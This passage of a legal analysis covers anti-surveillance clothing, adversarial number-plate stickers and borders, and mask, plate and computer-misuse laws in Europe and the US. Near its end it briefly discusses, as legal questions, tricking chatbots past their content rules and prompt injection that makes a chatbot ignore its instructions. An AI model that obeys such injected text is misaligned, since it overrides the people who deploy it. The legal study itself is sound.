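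Finally, the lawyers argue that a wider reading would oblige everyone to submit to facial recognition, contrary to the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. This argument is strong against a reading that covers every street, since people cannot avoid every camera on their way to work. It is weaker against a ban that applies only at demonstrations. Such a ban would remove one way of avoiding the software for a few hours, and a court would have to weigh that loss against the risk of violence at the event.

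The opinion also describes the clothes as a defence against facial recognition, although Cap_able tests them on an object detector. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), biometric data result from technical processing that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. A box labelled "person" does not identify anyone, so it falls outside the special protection for biometric data, on which the lawyers rely heavily. (Video of an identifiable person is still personal data.) The difference between detection and identification weakens the privacy argument for the jumper but strengthens the argument that wearing it is legal under the mask laws, because a garment that does not affect identification can hardly make its wearer difficult to recognise.

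### What Italy changed in 2026

The meaning of Article 5 matters more since Italy's parliament approved a new security decree in April 2026. The consolidated text in the official gazette, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Testo del decreto-legge 24 febbraio 2026, n. 23* (2026), uses the 1975 definition in two new rules:

- During police operations at demonstrations, officers may take a person to a police station and hold them for up to 12 hours. There must be a present danger to public order, and officers must have well-founded reason to believe that the person is acting in a way that endangers the peaceful course of the event. Possession of an item covered by Article 5 can count as evidence. The police must tell a prosecutor at once, who orders the person's release if the conditions are not met.
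- Anyone who disturbs a public meeting faces a fine of €500 to €3,000, unless the act is a crime. The fine is €2,000 to €10,000 for people who make themselves difficult to recognise by the means listed in Article 5.

Carrying a detection-evading jumper in a rucksack could help to justify detaining someone only if a court decided that the jumper falls under Article 5.

### The AI Act binds operators, not wearers

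Blengino and colleagues relied on the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which banned police from identifying people by their faces or other biometric features in public places in real time, with a few exceptions. The final Act kept this structure, and Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. Police may use such systems only where strictly necessary, for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
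- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years (the draft set the minimum at three)

Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They need advance authorisation from a court or an independent authority, though in urgent cases they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. A country that wants to use the exceptions must also pass its own law.

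None of this requires passers-by to be recognisable or gives them an express right to evade the software. Article 5 also does not ban the cameras the jumper is designed to evade, because those cameras do not identify anyone.

Italy has since written such a law. Rijtano (2026), in *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome’s Olympic Stadium*, reports that the government approved a decree on police facial recognition on 4 August 2026 but had not published it by 9 September. A written submission on the draft, published by Italy's lower house, the Camera dei deputati (2026), distinguishes three uses: real-time identification to prevent crime, after-the-fact facial recognition at places and events with public-order risks, and real-time identification within criminal proceedings. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* lists terrorism and searches for missing people, kidnapping victims and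 trafficking victims among the reasons for real-time use.

The first version would have converted the faces of everyone at sensitive events, including demonstrations, into biometric data and kept the data for seven days. Italy's data protection authority objected in July that this did not comply with the AI Act. According to press reports that Rijtano cites, the revised version would store photographs of everyone for seven days but convert them into biometric data only after a crime.

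This makes the 2023 opinion partly out of date, because the opinion treated real-time facial recognition in Italy as illegitimate for lack of a legal basis. But the lawyers anticipated the change and argued that a law authorising the technology would still not oblige people to let it identify them. That seems right, just as a power to intercept phone calls does not oblige anyone to make them. However, a government has a better argument for banning clothes that defeat its facial recognition system if the system is lawful.

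### British protests

Police in England and Wales have two powers over disguises. The older one, section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, lets an officer in an authorised area order a person to remove an item if the officer reasonably believes the person is wearing it "wholly or mainly" to conceal their identity. Someone who complies commits no offence.

Section 157 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence for anyone in a designated place to wear or otherwise use an item that "conceals their identity or another person's identity". No order is needed. The maximum penalty is a month in prison, a £1,000 fine or both. An inspector can designate an area for up to 24 hours if they reasonably believe that a protest is taking place or may take place there, that it has involved or is likely to involve offences, and that designation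 is expedient to prevent or limit them. A superintendent can add another 24 hours. The offence applies only if the police have taken all reasonable steps to tell the public about the designation. It covers everyone in the area, whether or not they are protesting.

The offence in section 157 does not require the accused to have had any particular purpose. They have a defence if they prove that they used the item for health, religious observance or work, but avoiding surveillance is not a defence. The burden on the accused is unusually heavy. For the Act's offence of carrying fireworks at a protest, the accused only has to produce enough evidence to raise an excuse, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

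The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes the offence's aim more narrowly, as stopping protesters from hiding their identity to avoid conviction. It explains that people could previously obey an order to uncover their faces and then cover them again elsewhere. It also says the offence will not apply to people wearing an item "for a different purpose, such as" religion, health or work. The words "such as" suggest an open list, but courts apply the Act, whose list is closed.

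The jumper should still fall outside section 157, because "identity" ordinarily means who somebody is, and a bare face shows that. A prosecutor who argued that the jumper concealed its wearer from police software would have to prove that it actually did, since the offence covers items that conceal, not items designed to conceal. Few of the published tests would help prove this. If a court accepted the argument, however, someone who had bought the jumper for its colours would be as guilty as someone who had bought it to avoid cameras, because the offence does not require a purpose of concealment.

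Make-up and printed glasses are more likely than knitwear to count as concealing identity, because they change how the face looks to people as well as to software. Face paint that stops friends from recognising the wearer could well conceal identity, though a court would have to decide whether paint is an "item".

*Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide by the British civil-liberties organisation Liberty, notes that the defences take effect only after arrest or when police decide on a charge, so a person in a medical mask could spend hours in custody before being able to rely on one. Liberty says people's reasons for covering their faces include protection from police surveillance and online exposure, and political expression, such as wearing a keffiyeh at a Palestine march. *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* (Whetton, 2025), written while the offence was still before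 Parliament, identified potential conflicts with the rights to free expression and assembly in Articles 10 and 11 of the European Convention.

### Germany, the United States and China

Unlike section 157, most rules elsewhere require some aim or intent to hide. The table compares them with the Italian and English rules.

| Rule | Act covered | Purpose required | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
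| Italy, Law 152/1975, Article 5 | Using a helmet or other means that makes a person difficult to recognise | None in the wording, but a justified reason excuses the act except at demonstrations | Public places and places open to the public |
| England and Wales, section 60AA | Failing to remove an item when an officer orders it | Officer reasonably believes the wearer mainly wants to conceal their identity | Areas that police have authorised |
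| England and Wales, section 157 | Wearing or using an item that conceals identity | None | Areas that police have designated for a protest |
| Germany, Assembly Act, section 17a | Taking part in a get-up suited to preventing identification | The circumstances must show that aim | Outdoor assemblies and other public outdoor events, and the way there |
| Virginia, state code | Wearing a mask, hood or device that hides a substantial part of the face | Intent to conceal identity | Public places, and private property without written consent |
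| Nassau County, New York, 2024 law | Wearing a mask or facial covering that disguises the face or voice | Intent to conceal identity | Public property, and private property without consent |

The German rule covers a get-up only if it is both suited to preventing identification and aimed at doing so. The jumper probably does not meet the first condition, because a pattern on the chest does not stop an officer from comparing a face with an identity card or a photograph. A wearer's admission that they wanted to avoid the cameras might satisfy the second. Several German states have replaced the federal Act with their own. Berlin's version covers only items aimed at preventing identification for the prosecution of an offence, so wanting to avoid routine monitoring would not be enough. These rules apply only at assemblies and public events, so a commuter could wear the jumper past the police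 cameras at Kotbusser Tor in Berlin, for which Weckert designed his shirt, without breaching them.

American mask laws vary by state and county, and many date from campaigns against the Ku Klux Klan. The two in the table concern the face, and Nassau County's also concerns the voice, so neither covers the jumper. New York's old state law, repealed in 2020, came closer. It applied to people who gathered in public masked or "in any manner disguised by unusual or unnatural attire", provided others present were disguised too. That wording might have covered a group in matching patterned jumpers, but prosecutors would still have had to show that the clothes disguised them.

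In a leading case, *Church of the American Knights of the Ku Klux Klan v. Kerik* (2004), a federal appeals court upheld New York's mask ban against Klan members who wanted to demonstrate in masks. The court reasoned that the mask added nothing to the message the robe and hood already conveyed, and found no constitutional right to conceal one's appearance at a public demonstration. In *State v. Miller* (1990), Georgia's Supreme Court also upheld its state's law against a Klan member, but limited it to people who know, or should know, that their mask will make others reasonably fear intimidation or violence. A patterned jumper would rarely cause such fear.

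China's regulations on public-security video systems, in force since April 2025, prohibit people from hindering the normal operation of certain official systems by spraying them, covering them or similar means. The named examples interfere with the equipment, whereas a camera still records a person wearing an adversarial pattern. "Similar means" could be read more broadly, though, and Chinese authorities have more discretion than most to do so. Separate rules on facial recognition, in force since June 2025, require that cameras using it in public places be necessary for public security and have visible signs. Like Article 5 of the AI Act, these rules bind the operator.

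### Avoiding a police camera

Police guidance on live facial recognition covers avoiding the cameras but not wearing patterned clothes. London's Metropolitan Police, which sets up cameras in busy streets and compares faces with a list of wanted people, has told the public that avoiding the cameras is neither an offence nor obstruction of the police. Someone who sees a sign about the cameras can therefore take another street.

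In 2019, during a police trial of facial recognition cameras in Romford, east London, officers stopped a man who had pulled his clothing up over the lower part of his face as he passed the cameras. They photographed him and, after an argument, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour. The fine was for his conduct during the stop, not for covering his face, but he might not have been stopped if he had left his face uncovered.

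The jumper in the test case would give such an officer less reason to act, since the face stays visible and the cameras would probably still compare it with the list. The jumper could still attract attention if an officer recognised the pattern. In England and Wales, police usually need reasonable grounds to suspect that a person is carrying stolen goods, drugs or weapons before searching for them, and a dislike of cameras gives no such grounds. In an area designated under section 157, the officer might believe that the jumper is a disguise and make an arrest that a court later finds mistaken.

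### Privacy and expression

If a parliament banned such clothes, wearers would rely on two arguments, one of which concerns privacy. Rachele Didero, the founder of Cap_able, is quoted in The Week as saying that people can refuse cookies online but have no such choice in the physical world. Blengino and colleagues compare the clothes with end-to-end encryption, which they regard as a legitimate use of the right to confidential communication even though it prevents lawful interception. The comparison is imperfect, because encryption protects a private conversation and the jumper is worn where anyone may look. But users of both keep a machine from reading something without disobeying anyone's order.

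European courts have so far used the right to privacy mainly to judge the conduct of the people running the cameras. A 2019 English judgment, quoted by Blengino and colleagues, called biometric data "intrinsically private" even when they come from a face that anyone can see, but found the police's use of facial recognition lawful. The Court of Appeal reversed that result in 2020, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the rights of a peaceful solo demonstrator after police used facial recognition to find and arrest him. Neither case decided what a person may wear to avoid such a system.

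The other argument is that the clothes are a form of speech. Nicole Scheller of the label Urban Privacy, also quoted by The Week, says the eye-catching designs raise awareness as well as protecting identity. The wearer has a stronger position than the Klan members in New York, whose masks added nothing to the message of their robes, because the jumper's pattern is the message. A government would also struggle to explain why a ban was necessary if the pattern did not work. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, told The Guardian that clothing that proved effective could end up banned.

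Some people also fear being watched at all. Gabrielli's *The Use of Facial Recognition Technologies in the Context of Peaceful Protest* warns of abuse and arbitrary use where safeguards are missing. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, which Blengino and colleagues cite, describes people who might avoid stations, city centres or cultural events because of the cameras. A garment that lets them go anyway would support the freedoms that surveillance discourages them from using.

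Governments defending a ban on adversarial clothing can cite *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld a French ban on covering the face in public. The court accepted that visible faces help people live together, but not that public safety justified a blanket ban without a general threat. The first argument does not apply to a jumper that leaves the face visible, so a government would have to rely on safety and show a more specific danger.

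### Shops, stadiums and public offices

Owners of private premises can restrict clothing more freely than the police can on a street. A shop, club or museum can generally require visitors to remove hoods, helmets or a particular jumper as a condition of entry, and can ask them to leave if they refuse. Anyone who then stays is trespassing, regardless of the mask laws. Anti-discrimination law limits such conditions where they disadvantage a protected group, as a ban on religious veils could, but people who prefer to wear detection-evading clothing are unlikely to count as one. Cap_able's garments are reversible, with no pattern on one side, so a visitor could comply by turning the jumper inside out.

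Owners still have legal duties even when visitors have agreed to a house rule. A shop in the EU that identifies customers by their faces, for example, needs a lawful basis under the GDPR, and banning clothes that interfere with identification does not provide one.

Mask laws can also apply in privately owned buildings. Italy's Article 5 covers places "open to the public", which can include a shop or a stadium. Public bodies can set entry conditions too. Lombardy bars people with covered faces from its public offices and hospitals. A Milan court accepted that this disadvantages Muslim women but found that the need to identify people for public safety justified it. The jumper would meet Lombardy's condition, since the rule concerns the face.

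A pattern on the torso may matter little where entry is controlled, as at Rome's Olympic Stadium. According to Rijtano, from 2021 to 2025 gate cameras took seven photographs of each person entering whenever the system was active. The stadium stored them for seven days with the ticket holder's name, date of birth and seat. After a crime, an operator could compare a suspect's face with those of all spectators. A fan in a detection-evading jumper would still have had an uncovered face and a ticket in their name. The Interior Ministry suspended the system in May 2025 at the data protection authority's request, because the system lacked an adequate legal basis.

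### The same jumper at a burglary

Carrying an ordinary object can be a crime if the person intends to commit a crime with it. In England and Wales, section 25 of the Theft Act 1968 makes it an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, for people away from home to have with them any article for use in connection with a burglary or theft. Gloves and torches can qualify, and so could a patterned jumper that someone wears to get past a warehouse camera and steal.

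The prosecution has to prove the intended use. Possessing an article made or adapted for burglary or theft counts as evidence of that use, but a clothing brand that sells jumpers as a privacy statement has not made them for burglary. A message to an accomplice about the warehouse's cameras would be far better evidence than the pattern. A commuter who has the same jumper but no plan to commit burglary or theft commits no offence under section 25.

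Italian law reaches a similar result by increasing the penalty for theft when the thief uses fraudulent means. In 2013 the joint criminal divisions of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, held that merely hiding goods in a bag or under clothes does not count. But Italian courts have treated bags lined to defeat shop alarms as fraudulent means. A jumper worn to defeat a shop's detector is more like a lined bag than an ordinary one, because the thief has brought it to get round a particular security measure.

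A thief could be guilty under section 25 even if the pattern failed and the camera detected them, because the offence depends on what they intended to do with the jumper.

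## Vehicles and number plates

Cars on public roads must display a number plate, which police, toll operators and witnesses use to trace the owner. Timothy Pastore, an American lawyer, writes in Security Business' *When Evading the Surveillance State Goes Too Far* (2026) that all fifty US states require plates to be visible and legible. A driver who hides a plate therefore breaks an existing duty, whereas someone wearing a patterned jumper usually breaks none. Privacy arguments are also weaker for drivers, because displaying the plate is a condition of using public roads.

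Many plate rules were written with human readers and obstructions such as mud and tinted covers in mind. A computed pattern can leave the number clear to a person but unreadable to a number-plate reader, so its legality depends on whether the law also protects reading by machine, as Florida's does.

### Florida's two offences

The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025), in force since 1 October 2025, raised the penalty in section 320.061 of Florida law and created a new section, 320.262. Doug Bankson, the state representative who sponsored the bill, says in *Legislature fixes license plate obscuring law* (2026) that a county sheriff's office brought it to him. He cites a 150% rise between 2022 and 2023 in drivers hiding plates to avoid tickets, but does not give the numbers behind it.

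Section 320.061 forbids altering the original appearance of a plate. It also forbids attaching a coating, covering "or other material onto or around any license plate" if the material interferes with the plate's legibility, angular visibility or "detectability", or with the ability to record it. The 2025 version covered interference with "any feature or detail" on the plate. Someone who knowingly breaks the section faces up to 60 days in jail and a $500 fine.

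The reference to recording was not new. Marsey (2025), a lawyer who advises police agencies, writes in *Navigating Florida's License Plate Visibility Statutes* that the substance of the section hardly changed, and that breaking it was a crime until 2010 and a traffic infraction after that.

A driver can act "knowingly" without intending to cheat. A driver who knows that a cover blocks cameras can be guilty even if they bought it to keep the plate clean. The section does not make clear whether the driver must know that the cover interferes, or only that it is there.

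Section 320.262 defines a "license plate obscuring device" as a "manual, electronic, or mechanical device" designed or adapted to be installed on a vehicle to switch between plates, flip a plate out of sight, or interfere with the legibility or detectability of a plate's main features or the ability to record them. The penalty depends on what the person does with the device.

| Act | Grade | Maximum penalty |
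|---|---|---|
| Buying or possessing a device | Second-degree misdemeanor | 60 days and $500 |
| Making, selling, offering or distributing one | First-degree misdemeanor | One year and $1,000 |
| Using one to help commit a crime, or to avoid detection or arrest for it | Third-degree felony | Five years and $5,000 |

Whether a device meets this definition depends on the purpose it was designed for, not on its owner's intent. A device designed to hide plates counts even if it fails. The section does not expressly require a buyer to know what the device is for, though a court might. The felony applies only if there is another crime, such as leaving the scene of a crash with injuries. An unpaid toll in Florida is normally a traffic infraction rather than a crime, so a toll evader would usually face only the lesser charge of possession.

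### A dealer's frame

Many Florida cars have license plate frames advertising a dealer or a sports team, and many of these cover the slogan "Sunshine State" at the bottom of the plate. Under the 2025 wording of section 320.061, such a frame was arguably "other material" around the plate, hiding a "feature or detail" on it. According to Osprey Observer's *Florida Clarifies License Plate Frame Law After Confusion* (2026), police in the town of Davie arrested a man because his frame covered the first "S" of the slogan.

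On 12 December 2025 the head of Florida's highway safety department sent every police agency in the state a memo, *Obscured License Plates* (Kerner, 2025). Under the memo, a frame is lawful if it leaves the plate number and the registration sticker visible. The frame may cover the slogan, and even part of the text at the top, as long as officers can identify the issuing state. The Davie arrest did not stand after the memo was issued.

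The memo changed enforcement but not the statute. It interpreted the phrase "primary features", which appears only in section 320.262, and did not address the wider wording of section 320.061. Kerner also cited a 2019 appeal ruling, *State v. Morris*, as a decision on section 320.061. Marsey writes that the case concerned a different section, which requires plates to be legible from 100 feet, and that no court had ruled on frames under section 320.061. The court in *Morris* allowed a frame that partly covered the slogan and the web address "MyFlorida.com". In 1997 another Florida court allowed a frame that covered the county name, partly because nobody could be expected to read it from 100 feet.

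Marsey also warned officers to issue drivers a criminal citation rather than take them into custody. In Florida, police can generally arrest someone for a misdemeanor without a warrant only if they see it happen. A 2012 ruling applied this rule to the moment when somebody attaches a cover, which officers rarely see.

The Florida Legislature then rewrote both sections in *SB 488* (2026), which limits them to the plate number and the sticker and exempts any "frame or decorative border" that does not obscure either. The change took effect on 1 October 2026, according to WFTV's *These new Florida laws are now in effect* (2026).

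### Benn Jordan's pattern

Plate readers first find the plate in an image and then convert its characters into text. Benn Jordan, an American musician and YouTuber, trained a program to generate small marks for the plate itself that disrupt this process. According to The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S*, systems such as YOLOv8 and OpenALPR then misread or missed the plate, while people could still read it.

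The Decoder calls the marks invisible, but Hackaday's *A Deep Dive On Creepy Cameras* (2025) describes black specks on a transparent sticker that look like digital mud. Neither The Decoder nor Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* gives a success rate, so the demonstration does not show how often the sticker would work on the road.

In Florida, a driver who put such a sticker on their own plate would probably break section 320.061. It would be easy to prove that the driver acted "knowingly", because nobody applies a computed pattern by accident. Interference with a plate reader would be harder to prove, because a reader that misses a plate leaves no record of the failure, and prosecutors might have to test the sticker on the same type of reader. They could avoid this by relying on the ban on altering a plate's appearance, which applies whether or not the sticker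 works. Someone who bought a used car without noticing the specks would have a defence. The 2026 amendment does not protect a driver who applied the sticker, because the sticker affects the number itself and is not a frame.

Section 320.262 is less certain to apply. Jordan's purpose matches the definition closely, but a court would have to decide whether a transparent sticker is a "manual, electronic, or mechanical device". If it is, merely possessing one made for a car is an offence, and the section has no exception for research. Carscoops reports that right-to-repair campaigner Louis Rossmann accuses Florida of criminalising tools that challenge surveillance, even when they hide nothing from people and play no part in a crime. His criticism is fair where it concerns possession. However, Carscoops describes the section as covering any device that interferes with a plate, when it covers only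 devices designed or adapted to do so.

### A printed border

Jordan suggested that the same idea might work in a plate holder that covers nothing. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, built something similar at the University of Texas at Austin. They printed a patterned border on a poster and mounted it behind the plate, visible on all sides without covering the number. The pattern makes the detector draw its box around both the plate and the border, so the text-reading software receives both, and letter-like shapes in the border mislead it.

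Kalidasu and Ganapathy computed the border with full access to fast-alpr, an open-source reader, using 240 photographs of one car. It cost less than $100, and AI coding assistants wrote the software. In tests on the real car, the border reduced correct readings by 49.2% overall and by 60% in full sun. A second border, designed to make the reader report a particular false number, succeeded in 13.8% of images. At night with a camera flash, the first border increased correct readings by 35%, probably because it helped the detector find the brightly reflecting plate. They did not test infrared cameras, which many plate readers use at night.

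They argue that the border is legal in Texas. Courts there have held that a frame is not an "insignia", which the law bans on plates, but that a frame is illegal if it covers any of the plate's text. Their border covers no text, but no court has ruled on a border designed to defeat a plate reader.

In Florida, the border would have been illegal under the 2025 wording for any driver who knew its effect, since it is material "around" a plate that interferes with recording. The 2026 exemption, which legislators wanted in order to protect sports fans, may have made it legal. The offence covers interference with detection and recording by machines, while the exemption depends only on whether the number is visible. A prosecutor could argue that "visibility" includes visibility to cameras, or that a border computed to defeat software is not decorative. But the exemption also covers plain frames,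 and Florida courts must interpret an unclear criminal law in the accused's favour.

### A patterned body wrap

A vehicle wrap that leaves the number plate clear does not alter the plate, though it may defeat plate readers that have to find the vehicle first. Section 320.061 of the Florida Statutes does not apply to film on the doors, because that film is not "around" the plate. Film on the bumper or tailgate may be around it, and a driver who knows that the film defeats plate readers could be guilty. A driver who bought the wrap for its colours would lack that knowledge.

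Under section 320.262, the maker's purpose would be crucial. The law would treat a film advertised as a way to defeat plate readers differently from an artist's design with the same effect, because the advertisement would show the purpose. Bill Swearingen's noRecognition project, whose wrapped Toyota drove past a Flock camera at Def Con, claims that its patterns defeat plate readers. As with the sticker, a court would first have to accept that printed film is a "device". If it did, selling the advertised film in Florida would be a first-degree misdemeanor.

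Wraps can also raise ordinary registration questions. British drivers, for example, must tell the licensing agency when they change a car's colour.

### A shirt printed with plates

The security researcher Kate Rose designed clothes covered with pictures of number plates. *This Shirt Hates Surveillance* explains that plate readers are meant to record the printed plates as if they were cars, filling their databases with noise. Although the shirt is meant to disrupt readers, neither Florida section covers it, because it is not attached to a plate or designed to be installed on a motor vehicle. Wearing it while driving would not change that. If the shirt showed a real driver's number, a reader might log that driver somewhere they had never been, but the plate-obscuring laws do not address such false records.

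### Flippers and everything else that defeats a camera

Several states have recently banned plate flippers, which turn or swap a plate. Other laws cover anything that defeats a camera, and only these are likely to apply to a computed pattern. The table compares the rules in five American states and Britain.

| Place | Plate flippers | Other ways to defeat a camera | Knowledge or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
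| Florida | Bans possession, manufacture and sale | Bans material on or around a plate that interferes with recording the number, with an exemption for frames | Knowing violation for material, design purpose for devices |
| California | Included in the general ban | Bans products that impair reading by eye or by police and toll devices | Altering a plate must be "to avoid" capture |
| New York | Included in the ban on selling obscuring devices | Bans selling material that distorts a recorded image of a plate | Owner must "knowingly" permit the vehicle's use |
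| Tennessee | Bans purchase, possession, manufacture and sale | General duty to keep plates legible | Depends on the offence |
| Illinois | Recent ban on obscuring devices | Bans covers designed to distort a traffic camera's image of the characters | Design purpose for covers |
| Britain | No separate ban, but driving with a hidden plate is an offence | Bans treating a plate in a way that impairs a true photographic image | None, but taking all reasonable steps is a defence for an obscured plate |

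Tennessee's law took effect in July 2024. According to Pastore, the maximum penalty is six months in jail for buyers, and nearly a year in jail and a $2,500 fine for sellers. Jordan's sticker does not move or swap a plate, so only the general rule that plates must be legible could apply to it.

California's wording is the broadest. The official summary in GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 1085* (2025) describes an existing ban on installing on a vehicle any frame, border, "product, or other device" that impairs the reading of its plate by a police-operated electronic device. Another part covers toll equipment. The product does not have to be near the plate, so the ban could apply to a body wrap as well as to a computed border. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 5201.1* describes a related ban on selling products that obscure a plate or are "intended to obscure" it, which would include products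 that do not work. The installation ban does not mention private readers, such as those in a shop's car park, whereas Florida's law does not distinguish by who runs the camera.

Pastore describes California's 2026 change as making it a crime to manufacture or sell flippers. California DMV's *DMV Highlights New Laws in 2026* describes a broader but less severe rule, under which manufacturing any product that obscures or is intended to obscure a plate is an infraction with a $1,000 fine. A driver who uses such a product faces a $250 fine, according to a California Senate analysis of *AB 1085*.

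New York law, as published by the State Senate, bans the sale of material that will "distort a recorded or photographic image" of a plate. This may not cover a computed sticker, because the camera still takes an accurate picture of the plate and the specks, and the software makes the error afterwards. Britain's 2001 regulations on displaying registration marks raise the same problem, because they protect the "true photographic image" rather than the software's reading of it. They also ban treatment that makes the characters harder to distinguish by eye, which visible specks might do. The maximum fine is £1,000. In New York, a court may dismiss some plate complaints if the driver fixes the problem by shortly after sunset on the next full business day, according to FindLaw's text of the *Vehicle and Traffic Law*.

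These differences undermine general claims that evading plate readers is legal. Max Harari, a researcher whose "Scarecrow" system features in The Blaze (2026), claims that drivers can evade readers without breaking any law, but the same method could be legal in Texas and illegal in California. Even campaigners against plate readers in Wilmington, North Carolina, who praise Jordan's video, tell drivers not to copy it. DeFlockILM's *The Sticker That Blinds Flock's AI* (2026) warns that putting such a sticker on a plate is almost certainly illegal in North Carolina.

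### What readers record besides the plate

Hiding the number plate does not make a car anonymous. Flock's cameras also record make, model, colour and alterations, according to Anderson's NPR report, *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). The company calls this information a "Vehicle Fingerprint". According to a 2024 company presentation quoted in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026), it includes decals, bumper stickers and roof racks, and officers can search it without a full plate number.

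A patterned wrap is therefore a risk unless it works almost every time. Schneier's *Flok License Plate Surveillance* cites a lawsuit in which a driver in Norfolk, Virginia, learned that the city's 176 cameras had recorded him 526 times between mid-February and early July. A wrap that hid his car from nine in ten cameras would still have left about 53 records. Each would have shown a car unlike almost any other in the city, so an officer could link them without reading the plate. A plain grey saloon with an unreadable plate would be much harder to follow.

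### The argument over plate readers

Supporters of strict laws point to the harm that hidden plates do to other people. Florida wanted to stop drivers from evading tolls and to identify those who crash and flee, according to the Osprey Observer. In California, the campaign group Streets For All sponsored the 2025 bill, arguing that higher penalties for manufacturers would protect pedestrians and cyclists (Office of Assemblymember Catherine Stefani, 2025). Police leaders told Anderson that plate readers help them find stolen cars and missing people, and a preliminary study suggests that the cameras deter car theft. Pastore considers evading tolls and traffic cameras lawbreaking, not a civil-liberties issue.

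Opponents object to a searchable history of everyone's movements. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told Anderson that police can look back at when people went to work, to the doctor or to a child's daycare. Officers have used the system to stalk former partners, and a Texas sheriff's office used it to track a woman who may have had an abortion. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past phone-location records, because those records reveal so much about private life. Lower courts have disagreed about whether a dense network of plate readers is similar enough to require a warrant too.

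Errors can harm innocent drivers. In Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, a writer says police wrongly detained him because someone had entered a stolen plate, 34 03 DTM, as 34 DTM. The cameras missed the small middle number on his own plate, 34 10 DTM, and reported a match. Jalopnik reports that a Los Angeles police audit found that 32% of the cars Flock cameras flagged as stolen were false alarms.

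Anderson also cites a Californian police analysis in which 71% of alerts involved a misread plate, which is probably the source of the 29% accuracy figure for Roseville. The 71% is a share of alerts, not of all plates read, so the cameras could still read most plates correctly. Suppose 100,000 cars pass, ten are stolen, and the software misreads 1,000 plates, 25 of them as a stolen car's number. It has read 99% of plates correctly, but 25 of its 35 alerts, or 71%, are wrong. A careful officer would catch most of these errors by comparing the photograph with the alert before stopping anyone.

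Jordan's sticker complicates the usual arguments because a witness to a crash, or a toll company employee looking at a photograph, could still read the number. But automatic tolling and stolen-car alerts depend on software, and a sticker that defeats a police reader may defeat those systems too. A driver cannot choose which cameras the pattern affects, so using it to prevent warrantless tracking may also disrupt toll collection.

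The Decoder argues that a business like Flock's would be almost inconceivable in the EU, because data-protection law requires a legal basis and a limited purpose for collecting such data. That kind of law does not rule out mass plate reading by the police, however. Britain has kept similar rules since leaving the EU, and its police store plate readings for up to a year and do not need a warrant for each search.

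Drivers who want less tracking can also pressure the bodies that pay for the cameras. DeFlock, a group that maps plate readers across the United States, told NPR that at least 100 cities had deactivated them or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies.

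## When fooling a detector counts as unlawful interference

Computer-misuse laws protect computers, including those that run detectors, so they could in principle apply to any pattern that someone shows to a camera, whereas mask laws are about faces and plate laws are about number plates. Legislators wrote computer-misuse laws to deal with break-ins, viruses and floods of unwanted traffic. No court appears to have decided whether these laws cover printed patterns.

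### Tricking and hacking

*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) applies the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, to invented cases based on real research. In one case, the founder of a driverless-car company alters stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars mistake them for speed-limit signs, and someone is hurt when a car misses a sign. In another, a shoplifter wears make-up that makes face recognition software mistake her for someone else, although staff and shoppers see her as usual.

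They found a good argument on each side. The altered sign arguably transmits "information" to the car, and the Act would almost certainly apply if the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software. But neither the founder nor the shoplifter bypasses a security measure, and it is a stretch to call a change in the street scene a transmission. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler won at video poker by pressing buttons in an order that exposed a software flaw. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused to treat his play as hacking.

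Calo and colleagues worried that a judge who stretched the Act to punish the founder would struggle to exempt people who wear anti-surveillance make-up. Courts have read the Act broadly when public safety was at stake. In *United States v. Mitra* (2005), an appeals court applied it to a man whose radio signals disrupted a police and emergency radio system.

### The American offence

The CFAA's best-known offence covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and so obtains information. A person walking past a camera obtains no information from it. The Supreme Court narrowed the access element in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer was paid to search a database and used his valid login to do it. The court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to open that part of the database.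 It compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down.

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that tricking a chatbot into breaking its content rules is like getting past a closed gate, because the rules are code and the user obtains text that the system should have withheld. Even if this is right, it does not cover someone who wears a patch, because the wearer obtains no information. It is more relevant to someone who computes a patch by repeatedly querying a company's online detector, because the scores are information. If that person has a valid account, the gate is probably open and breaking the terms of use would be a matter for contract law, but using a stolen password would be an offence.

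A separate offence, which does not require access, punishes anyone who knowingly causes "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. Nearly every computer connected to the internet is protected. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar examined this offence in relation to prompt injection, which uses crafted text to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. Their reasoning partly applies to patches.

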